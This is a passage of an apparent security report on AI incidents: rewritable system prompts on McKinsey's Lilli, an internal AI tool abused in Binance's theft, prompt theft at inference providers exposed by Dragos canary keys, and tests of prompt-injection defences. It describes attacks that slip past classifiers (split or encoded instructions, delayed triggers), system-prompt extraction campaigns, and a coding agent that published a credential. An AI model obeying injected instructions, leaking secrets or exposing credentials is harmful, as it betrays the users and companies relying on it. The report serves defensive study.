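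A company can configure its database to record every change and can keep old versions of its prompts, so CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt leaves no log trail is not true in general. CodeWall also says that companies rarely take these precautions, but gives no figures.

D'Angelo recommends managing prompts, retrieval rules and access settings as controlled configuration instead of as records that the application can change. For example, a company can keep system prompts with the program's code, so that a colleague has to review each change before release. This slows urgent corrections, and on a platform like Lilli no reviewer could check every assistant's instructions. CodeWall counted 384,000 assistants there, nearly seven for each account, which suggests that employees were creating their own.

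Narrower database permissions would help in both cases. The part of Lilli that saved searches needed to add records to one table and had no obvious need to change system prompts. If it had used a database account limited to that task, the same SQL injection could not have rewritten the prompts and would probably have exposed far fewer messages.

A company can also detect changes to a prompt by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, before each use and comparing it with the approved version's hash. The approved hash must be stored where the application cannot write, since an attacker could otherwise replace the prompt and its hash together. If the company records the prompt's version with each answer, then after an incident it can find the answers that an altered prompt influenced and warn the people who received them.

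These checks cover only the prompt. D'Angelo notes that someone who can edit the data behind the search can change which documents an assistant retrieves, and therefore its answers, without changing the system prompt.

### An AI failure or an ordinary one

D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, argues that the Lilli incident was an ordinary application security failure that reached an AI system. Nobody had to trick the model, and software without any AI can have the same missing logins and unsafe SQL. D'Angelo says the model "became the interface to a compromised application". CodeWall agrees that SQL injection is one of the oldest kinds of flaw, but emphasises the prompts, which it calls companies' new "crown jewel" assets.

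Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, accepts parts of both views. "This wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core," he said in remarks quoted by The Stack. But he considers the ability to silently change how Lilli answers every employee a separate risk, one that traditional security frameworks have no category for.

Rai overstates the gap in the frameworks. Security staff have long treated unauthorised changes to data and settings as a threat to what they call integrity. The effects of a changed prompt, however, are unusually hard to see. If someone tampers with the exchange rate in a payment system, the totals are wrong and an accountant can prove it. A model's advice varies even when its prompt hasn't changed, and there is often no single correct version to compare it with.

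How a company classifies the Lilli incident affects what it does next. A company that saw it as a model failure might buy a prompt injection filter, which would not have protected the endpoint, while one that saw only a web flaw might repair the endpoint but leave its prompts exposed to the next database flaw. D'Angelo is right about how CodeWall got in, but so is Rai that the access could have allowed a kind of harm that a stolen database alone would not.

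An AI agent also carried out the attack. If Price's figures of two hours and $20 are typical, it is now worthwhile for attackers to search for obscure flaws in systems that did not justify days of a skilled person's time. One published success is weak evidence that the figures are typical, because it does not show how many other targets the agent tried and failed to breach.

### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

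Binance published an initial report on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the sequence of events, using the report's labels for three employees, Engineers A, B and C.

Engineer A worked on the systems that run Binance's cryptocurrency wallets. In June, the engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Apple computers. The engineer had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance detected the malware, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned Engineer A's role and who else worked on the wallets.

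In September, someone posing as a project director approached Engineer B on a genuine recruitment site. Engineer B interviewed first with a supposed HR representative, then with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The interviewer asked the engineer to download a coding exercise onto a work computer. The exercise installed malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

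On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the computers of Engineer A and Engineer C, who also worked on the wallets. Engineer A's computer held a token (a digital key) for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

Nine days later, the attackers logged in to Engineer C's computer and used Engineer A's stolen credentials to deploy their own container. The container ran a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet. The service signed the transfers for the attackers, so they did not need to steal a wallet's private key. They took almost $400 million in the first transactions and then $1.4 billion in bitcoin, according to Greig.

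The attackers also used the signing service to give a program they controlled on the Ethereum blockchain partial rights over one of Binance's wallets. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, an article on a small cryptocurrency site, explains why these rights were hard to cancel. Binance had divided control of the wallet so that no single key could operate it. This protects against the theft of one key, but it also meant that no single key could revoke the rights, so Binance had to devise a way to revoke them during the attack. Suspending customers' withdrawals had not stopped all the transfers. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the last transfer nearly four hours after the first.

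Binance put the total at $6.34 billion. By the time of the report, it and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of that. Binance has promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies involvement.

### What Binance has not disclosed about the AI tool

Accounts of the AI tool's part in the theft differ. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets. The article's own timeline and the more detailed accounts place its use nine days before the theft, when the attackers took over the two engineers' computers. None of these connects the tool with the signing service.

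Onchain Diary points out that Binance's report does not explain how the attackers used the tool. The published accounts also leave out what the tool was for, which systems it could reach, and whether it acted with the user's permissions or its own. They report only that using it helped the attackers take over the computers of two people who worked on the wallets. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, which could mean that they broke into the tool or that they simply used it as Engineer B.

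The table sets out four ways it could have happened. All are conjecture, but each would call for a different control.

| Possible use of the tool | What the tool would have needed | What would have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on colleagues' computers | Administrative rights over staff computers | Narrower rights, and approval by the computer's user |
| Revealing passwords or keys for other systems | Stored credentials, or access to files containing them | Keeping credentials out of its reach, and replacing them often |
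| Delivering malware to colleagues who used it | Code or instructions that Engineer B could change | Review of changes, and integrity checks like those for prompts |
| Finding information for a separate break-in | Access to internal documents or messages | Searching only with the permissions of the person asking |

The attackers already controlled Engineer B's computer, so if the tool could do only what Engineer B was allowed to do, it may have given them little more than speed. If the tool had wider rights than its users, which would be an example of excessive agency, the attackers could have used it to move from the access of a less sensitive job to that of a more sensitive one.

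According to Muncaster, Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The rebuild suggests that access was part of the problem, although a careful company would rebuild any system that attackers had touched. Binance has also hired a security company to validate its findings.

### Ori Segal on what was new

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal considers this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what criminals can do with a victim's AI, rather than the more common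 question of what they can do with their own.

The published sequence largely supports Segal. AI appears in only one other step, in June, when an engineer searching for an AI coding tool found the malicious advertisement, and any other popular program could have served as bait. But Segal's list omits the Ethereum rights, which Binance describes as an "advanced transaction-authorisation method" and which made the theft harder to stop. That method may have been unusual too, though it needed no AI. The attackers also may not have depended on the AI tool they used, because they already controlled a computer inside the company and might have found another way to Engineers A and C.

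Ten days before Segal's interview appeared, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasised attackers' use of AI instead, telling Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). The published accounts of the Binance theft describe no step that relied on the attackers' own AI, though Zhao's claim may be true of hacking in general, and CodeWall's two-hour break-in is an example.

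Most of the useful precautions are therefore ordinary. Segal advises staff to run outside code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards. This would probably have contained the coding exercise even if Engineer B suspected nothing. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so its chief executive has no obvious commercial reason to recommend a free measure that doesn't rely on detection.

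Segal also wants companies to promise not to punish employees who report running a suspicious file while looking for another job, because reporting the file means admitting to the job hunt. Segal has no information on whether this concern caused any delay at Binance.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, quoted by Muncaster, calls for tighter control over what staff can download and run on company laptops. Reguly concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting the developers' work.

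### Comparing the two cases

CodeWall was conducting research and reported what it found, so the worst uses of its access to Lilli remain hypothetical. The public knows roughly what the flaw was, but not how much anyone could have taken or changed. At Binance, the loss is undisputed but the AI tool's weakness is not yet known, so Lilli is the better case for learning how an AI platform can fail. The Binance theft does show how much can be at stake when an attacker gets hold of an employee's access to such a tool.

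The failures were also in different places. CodeWall entered without an account, through the software beneath the model. The thieves at Binance already had an employee's computer, and requests from it may have looked legitimate to the AI tool. Requiring a login on every endpoint would have prevented CodeWall's agent from reaching the SQL flaw, but it would not have stopped someone who had taken over Engineer B's session.

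A security test using only hostile prompts would have missed the way into Lilli, and might well have missed whatever went wrong at Binance. For a platform like Lilli, an assessor can also try calling every endpoint without logging in, and ask the database administrator which accounts can change a system prompt.

For a tool like Binance's, the assessor can start by assuming that an attacker controls one ordinary employee's computer, then check the tool's logs and permissions for what that employee could make it do to other people's computers. To confirm the findings harmlessly, the assessor can log in as an ordinary engineer and, with a colleague's consent, ask the tool to create an empty file on the colleague's computer. If the file appears without the colleague approving anything on screen, an attacker in the engineer's place could have put malware there.

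## Data sent to outside AI services: staff uploads and prompts stolen at hosting providers

Lilli and Binance's AI tool were internal systems, so each company could search its own logs after the attack. When an employee pastes a contract into an outside firm's chatbot, or the company's software calls a model the firm runs, the company cannot search that firm's logs. The firm may keep the text or pass it on, and an intruder there may copy it.

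### What staff upload

*Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports findings from the security company Zscaler that employees transferred 93% more company data to AI tools in 2025 than a year earlier. Zscaler inspects its customers' internet traffic and analysed 989.3 billion AI transactions that passed through its cloud in 2025. The figure therefore covers only companies that pay for such a service, and it probably excludes data their employees send from personal phones.

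Palmer's article doesn't make clear whether the 93% includes blocked attempts. The text refers to data that employees uploaded, but the summary refers to data they tried to upload. The headline also describes the data as sensitive, while the 93% in the text applies to company data in general.

Zscaler's count of data loss prevention (DLP) violations is a closer measure of sensitive data. Zscaler recorded over 410 million violations involving ChatGPT, up 99% in a year, and over 242 million involving the coding assistant Codium, up 100%. A violation means the data matched a rule, such as one for financial records or source code. DLP software does not block every match, so this count may also mix leaks with blocked attempts.

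None of these figures shows that employees became more careless. Violations would double if twice as many people used AI tools and each person behaved as before, and Palmer does not report how much the number of users grew.

Grammarly accounted for 38% of the transfers and ChatGPT for 21%. Grammarly checks text as people write it, so an employee can send it a confidential letter without deciding to upload anything. A rule against pasting secrets into chatbots does little to prevent this. Zscaler recommends that companies list every application with AI features, including ordinary office software, and keep default-on features switched off until someone has reviewed them.

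### Two million prompts with decoys inside

Upload figures don't show who reads the data after it leaves a company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment on this question by the security company Dragos, where HD Moore is chief research officer. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Many of these services rely on inference providers, companies that run models on their own servers and charge for each request.

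Dragos planted canary tokens in every prompt. These are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, and they included web links, passwords, and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts in which Dragos logged every action, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each secret appeared in one prompt and nowhere else, so when someone tried a key, Dragos could identify the prompt, model, route, and privacy setting involved.

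Planted keys yield few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them and nobody could plausibly guess them. Most security monitoring, by contrast, has to distinguish thieves from employees doing legitimate work. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence because software opens links for many reasons, such as checking them for malware. The visit proves that some system extracted the link, but not that a person read the prompt or meant harm.

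No alarm goes off if a thief copies prompts but never uses the secrets in them, if a provider trains a model on the prompts, or if an attacker recognises the bait. For example, someone who steals a merger plan can profit from it without logging in anywhere. A prompt may therefore have leaked even if no alarm went off, so Dragos's results are a minimum.

The alarm also does not show which company leaked the prompt if several handled it. A router, or aggregator, forwards a customer's request to one of many providers, which may forward it again. Moore's team therefore also traced the routes, using links that revealed the address of each system that opened them and error messages that exposed the next company in the chain. Of about two thousand routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

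### Three compromised providers

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dates from mid-July, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News. The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the decoys, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

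In the largest breach, Dragos sent one provider about 200 AWS keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attackers got every one. This suggests that they were copying nearly every request, because copying a random 98% of requests would have given them less than a 2% chance of catching all 200. But they may have kept only the requests that contained keys, so the result does not prove that they stored every customer's prompts.

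Some of these keys came from requests that the provider rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they reached the provider. KBY Technologies notes that this is Dragos's interpretation and is unconfirmed, but it is hard to see how an intruder deeper in the provider's systems could have obtained requests that never got that far.

The attackers tested some keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched for more credentials and tried to create their own user accounts, which would have let them back in after the owner cancelled the stolen key. They found nothing in Dragos's empty accounts, but with a real company's key they could have reached data that nobody had sent to an AI service.

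One attacker appears to have had access to two of the providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both. On 1 November, the attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, but only to check that keys they already had still worked, so the tool does not explain the theft.

### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On an inference marketplace that Dragos does not name, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models at low prices, switched on request logging and collected the prompts they received. These sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller in France took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand, then tested several AWS keys from the same computer.

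Some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys, according to Dragos findings relayed by Cornelißen (2026) in *Dragos*. Sellers who pay nothing for the model can easily undercut honest ones. Months earlier, in June, China's Ministry of State Security had warned developers about similar problems, namely privacy breaches and illicit data trading at unofficial services that relay requests to foreign models (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

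Prompts could reach the marketplace even from customers who avoided it. One of the keys that the person in France tested had gone through a separate router, which forwarded part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding this traffic.

### The links that MiniMax opened

Dragos also described a Chinese AI lab whose system opened the planted links for over half of the test prompts that the lab's models received from July to October. Dragos's post did not name the lab. On 26 November, Reuters reported that it was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

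The system fetched links from about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The markings gave no visible protection. Choosing an American host did not reliably prevent the fetching either, because prompts sent to US providers that resell the lab's models also triggered it.

MiniMax responded on 24 November that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The company has since disabled this on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

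A security scanner could account for most of the visits, but two other findings are harder to explain. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so Dragos concludes that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the person could also have found the full link in a security log, for instance as a staff member investigating Dragos's complaint.

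Someone also tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only in prompts for this lab's models. A program that checks links for threats has no obvious reason to do that. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or the download attempts.

Even by its own account, MiniMax kept links from requests marked for zero data retention. Links alone can be a serious leak, because some open shared documents for anyone who has them. One large US provider also revisited a link, and was still fetching it more than two months after Dragos had sent it in a single request to the provider's search service.

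### What OpenRouter and the providers did

Dragos had sent some prompts through OpenRouter, a router that advertises more than 600 models from over 80 providers. On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. OpenRouter also withdrew zero data retention eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some of these endpoints belonged to providers that researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven leaks.

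OpenRouter stated that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Dragos's results do not contradict this, but it does not protect a customer whose prompt OpenRouter sent to a compromised provider. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, interprets OpenRouter's privacy policy to mean that OpenRouter neither controls nor guarantees how providers handle data. OpenRouter now plans to run its own decoy tests continually and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties.

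Several providers have published explanations. The table gives their own accounts.

| Provider | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of prompt samples | Requests to three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An intruder took over a server that lacked the full security settings and could read requests during processing | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
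| Novita | A routing error sent requests on to MiniMax's own service | Some requests to MiniMax models; no dates given |
| MiniMax | A security system extracted links and opened some of them | Some forwarded requests, including ones marked zero data retention |

Together AI had collected the samples of customer prompts for software testing. They included five decoy credentials from security researchers, according to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026). TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider who downloaded the samples also tested secrets found in them. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

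Atlas Cloud, another company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers who had used three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

Dragos has not named the three providers that attackers broke into, and by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three it removed. They may not be the same three. No one can estimate an industry-wide breach rate from these three breaches without knowing how many providers Dragos tested and how many thefts set off no alarm.

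The software developer Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, disputes that this was a security breach. Rašić argues that the system worked as designed and that some providers broke their promises, which makes the zero data retention flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". This account fits the marketplace sellers, and MiniMax's conduct if its explanation is right, but not the break-ins that Dragos found or Phala's statement that an intruder took over one of its servers.

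### What zero data retention covers

OpenAI promises eligible customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The promise applies to customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, so it does not protect a contract that an employee pastes into a personal ChatGPT account. OpenRouter defines zero data retention a little more loosely, as "no routine storage after processing".

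Both definitions concern what happens after processing. To answer a prompt, the provider's software has to hold it in readable form, at least briefly. An intruder on that server can copy the text during that time and keep the copy, even if the provider doesn't store the prompt. If the attackers in the October breach were copying requests on arrival, they probably had the text before the provider's software applied the retention setting.

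Special hardware that isolates requests from the rest of the server can also fail to protect them during processing. NEAR AI uses such hardware for its confidential mode. On 8 November, an intruder got in through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran NEAR AI's models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as they were processed, including those in confidential mode.

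Zero data retention limits how much an intruder can take. The intruder at Phala could read requests for about 18 days. If a provider stores prompts for 30 days, an intruder who stays for 18 can take up to 48 days' worth, including 30 days from before the break-in. If the provider stores no prompts, the intruder gets only those that arrive during the 18 days, and a backup stolen a month later would contain no prompts.

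This benefit depends on every company in the chain keeping the promise. Dragos points out that the flag binds only the company that receives the request from the customer, but every company along the route can see the whole prompt and the answer.

### What a supplier review can verify

A reviewer can begin with the supplier's subprocessors, the other companies that handle data on its behalf. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a November 2026 breach at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a workplace application. A company that had reviewed only Notion would have missed this risk. Data protection law often requires suppliers to disclose subprocessors, so most should be able to provide a list and agree to announce changes to it.

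The list may be incomplete, as customers of the router that secretly used the marketplace found out. According to a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, buyers often lack the bargaining power or technical visibility to check companies further up the chain, so they trust them without verification. A small firm cannot make a large provider open its servers to inspection, but it can choose a route with fewer companies on it. Dragos regards buying directly from the company that runs the model as the way to use an outside service with the least exposure. Running a model on the firm's own hardware removes the outside provider, but Dragos considers this sensible for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

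If the company uses a router, its developers can choose the providers instead of accepting the default pool. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not providers that store them. Separate settings restrict requests to zero data retention endpoints or exclude providers that may store data. Dragos advises customers to check that these settings change where requests go. A developer can do this by sending the same harmless request with a setting on and off and comparing which providers handle it.

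Questions about logging have to be specific, because a supplier might honestly answer that it does not store prompts if the person answering thinks only of the main database. Together AI's leaked prompts were samples for software testing, and MiniMax kept links in a security log. The reviewer should therefore ask about test samples, security logs, error reports and backups, and about who can read each of them and when the supplier deletes it. The answers don't prove what the supplier does, but it is easier to hold a supplier accountable for a false answer if the answer was specific.

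Customers have full control over whether keys appear in their prompts. Many keys have a recognisable format, so ordinary code can find and remove them before a request leaves the company. The model also rarely needs to see a key. It can call a tool to fetch a customer's record, and the tool can add the key outside the model's context. Where a key might still get through, giving it a short lifetime helps more than planning to replace it after a warning. Together AI disclosed its leak in late November, four months after the last of the main dates, while the attackers Dragos watched tried some keys within hours. These measures do not protect other confidential information in the prompt, such as a merger plan, because code that looks for keys will not detect it.

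A company can also run its own canary tests. Free tools exist for related purposes. For example, the newsletter tl;dr sec describes one from the security company Tracebit that places decoy AWS keys in the systems that build software. To test an AI supplier, a security engineer could create a key to an empty account, put it in an invented document and send the document by the same route as real work. Each supplier and each privacy setting needs a different key so that an alarm shows which one leaked. Using a spare key deliberately would confirm that the alarm works.

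How often a company sends decoys affects what the test can find. Suppose an intruder copies all traffic for six hours on one day. If the company sends one decoy a day at a random time, there is a 25% chance that the intruder copies it. If it sends one every hour, the intruder will copy about six. Even then, the company detects the theft only if the thief tries a decoy key, so a month without a detection is weak evidence that a supplier is safe. Even one use of a key is strong evidence of a leak, and the company should then replace every real credential it has sent by that route and send nothing confidential there until the supplier has explained who read the prompt.

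## Which defences against prompt injection hold up in tests

A decoy key can show that a supplier leaks prompts, but it doesn't stop a company's own assistant from obeying instructions in a stranger's email. Companies have three types of defence against such prompt injection. Filters are meant to detect hostile text or block its effects. Training the model and marking untrusted data make the model less likely to follow instructions in that data. Design limits restrict what the model can do after an attacker fools it, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen.

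### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

An input classifier scans each email or web page before the main model processes it and estimates whether it contains an injection. An output filter checks what the model produces, such as an answer or a request to send something. Google uses both with Gemini, and lists classifiers for injected content, the removal of suspicious web addresses from answers, and a step in which the user confirms an action.

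Hostile text can look harmless, which is how EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that more training data would not settle. A document contains an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user wanted a summary of the document, the instruction is only content to report. If the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. A classifier that sees only the document cannot distinguish these cases.

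Chang and colleagues also describe attacks that a classifier can miss. An attacker can split the instructions between two web pages, each harmless alone, or write them in an encoding that the main model understands and the classifier does not. Some defences run a trial task to see whether the text changes the agent's behaviour. An attacker can evade them with instructions that take effect only after a later event, such as the user asking to pay an invoice.

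Classifiers also flag legitimate messages. Suppose a company receives 20,000 emails a day, two of them hostile, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary mail. The classifier would hold back about 100 legitimate emails a day to catch at most two attacks, and staff would soon ask for a more lenient setting.

An output filter has an easier job when the company knows exactly which text must not get out, as it does with a password.

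### Nine set-ups for keeping a secret

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and tried to extract them through ordinary chat messages. An attacking model sent ten messages per round and received the replies. It then refined the most successful messages and also tried new approaches. Attacker and defender both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

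Each campaign ran until the attacker scored at least 0.9 out of 1 or 500 rounds had passed. Each secret was worth 0.3, and fragments of the instructions were worth less. The table shows how long each set-up lasted.

| Set-up | Round in which the attacker reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Filter and classifier on the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Labels marking the user's text as data | 84 |
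| System prompt given priority over the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of these defences together | Not in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of these defences plus the output filter | Not in 500 rounds |

After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the attacker had obtained only a fragment of the instructions, so putting the rules at both ends of the prompt looked almost perfect. The defence later failed completely, and a company that stopped testing after 25 rounds would have approved it.

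The output filter blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt, and Deep and colleagues recorded no leak in six runs of 500 rounds. (They put the total at 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.) This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring program also counted a leak only if an answer contained exact text from the system prompt. The filter therefore blocked almost exactly what the program counted, and any working filter would almost certainly have scored zero. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, both the filter and the scoring program would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also used the scores to choose which messages to develop, so repeated zeros gave it little information for improving its attacks.

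The filter is still worth having. It costs little, and no clever wording can persuade a text comparison to give a different result.

The other defences worked better together than separately. When they were combined without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted some information, and the highest score among them was 0.1, less than the score for a single secret. Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually failed, but by their own measure no attack extracted a secret from this combination.

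In tests, three models with default safety settings and no added defence each disclosed all three secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, but the attacker needed 300 rounds to get all three from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one reply. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was the weaker attacker.

Most of the team works at Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind, and the paper recommends the company's services. Its most useful advice, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also give, is to keep secrets out of the prompt, and that requires no product. Filtering exact text helps much less with the ordinary contents of a mailbox, because the assistant is supposed to show those to the user.

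### Training models to resist

Model makers try to get the model itself to respect the ranking of authority described earlier, which gives retrieved text no authority. A developer can mark untrusted text with labels or special characters and tell the model to treat it as data. This takes almost no effort, but Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh labels, which may explain why the labels in the table lasted only 84 rounds.

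Developers can train the model itself to resist injections. Google DeepMind (2025) had an automated attacker produce realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. It reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an attacking model it developed through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

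Companies report the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates from GPT-Red's attacks and from a test by Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions, on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (22 September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. VentureBeat summarised the rates that Anthropic published in February for an older model, Opus 4.6. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models by June 2026, according to VentureBeat. The Gemini figures below come from Google DeepMind's research on older models, as SecurityWeek reported it.

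| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
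| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, no added safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Email task, adaptive attacker | – | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Email task, adaptive attacker | – | 53.6% |

Direct injection seems easier to train against. In OpenAI's own tests, users' attempts to override the developer's instructions succeeded against Astra about once in 10,000 tries. That rate doesn't apply to attempts to cheat a shop's refund policy, because a model can follow the developer's instructions and still approve a refund based on a customer's lie about a damaged parcel.

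### FrontierBreach: current models on office work

In November 2026, PromptArmor, the company that tested Atlassian's Rovo, published *FrontierBreach*, a comparison of 22 models. It uses tasks from GDPval, an existing collection of professional tasks, and adds hostile content modelled on attacks that PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while an attacker tries to make it leak data, install ransomware or tamper with a system.

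Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models in the original comparison. The table shows some of them, and Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Maker | Attack success rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
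| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error for the first four models overlap with their neighbours', so these results are not a sound basis for choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The differences between the top and the middle of the table are too large to be due to chance. A company that chose Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut the success rate of these attacks by more than three quarters.

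The percentages all fit 210 runs per model, which would mean 42 test cases with five runs each. If so, the margins understate the true uncertainty, because five runs of one case provide less information than runs of five different cases.

Newer versions of a model are not always harder to attack, as Zhang's customer service tests also showed. xAI's attack success rate fell sharply between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, but Moonshot's rose from 31.4% to 50.0% between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. An assistant that moves to a new model automatically could therefore become easier to attack, so companies should repeat their injection tests whenever the model changes.

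PromptArmor sells AI risk services and benefits from alarming results. It also set out to find attacks that beat current models, so its rates don't show how often an average hostile email would succeed. The comparison between models is more useful than the percentages, because PromptArmor tested every model on the same tasks at the same effort setting.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

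A fixed test contains only attacks written before the attacker saw the defence, whereas a real attacker can look at a refusal, change the wording and try again. In October 2025, researchers showed that attackers who adapt this way defeat most published defences, including many with near-perfect results in their designers' own tests.

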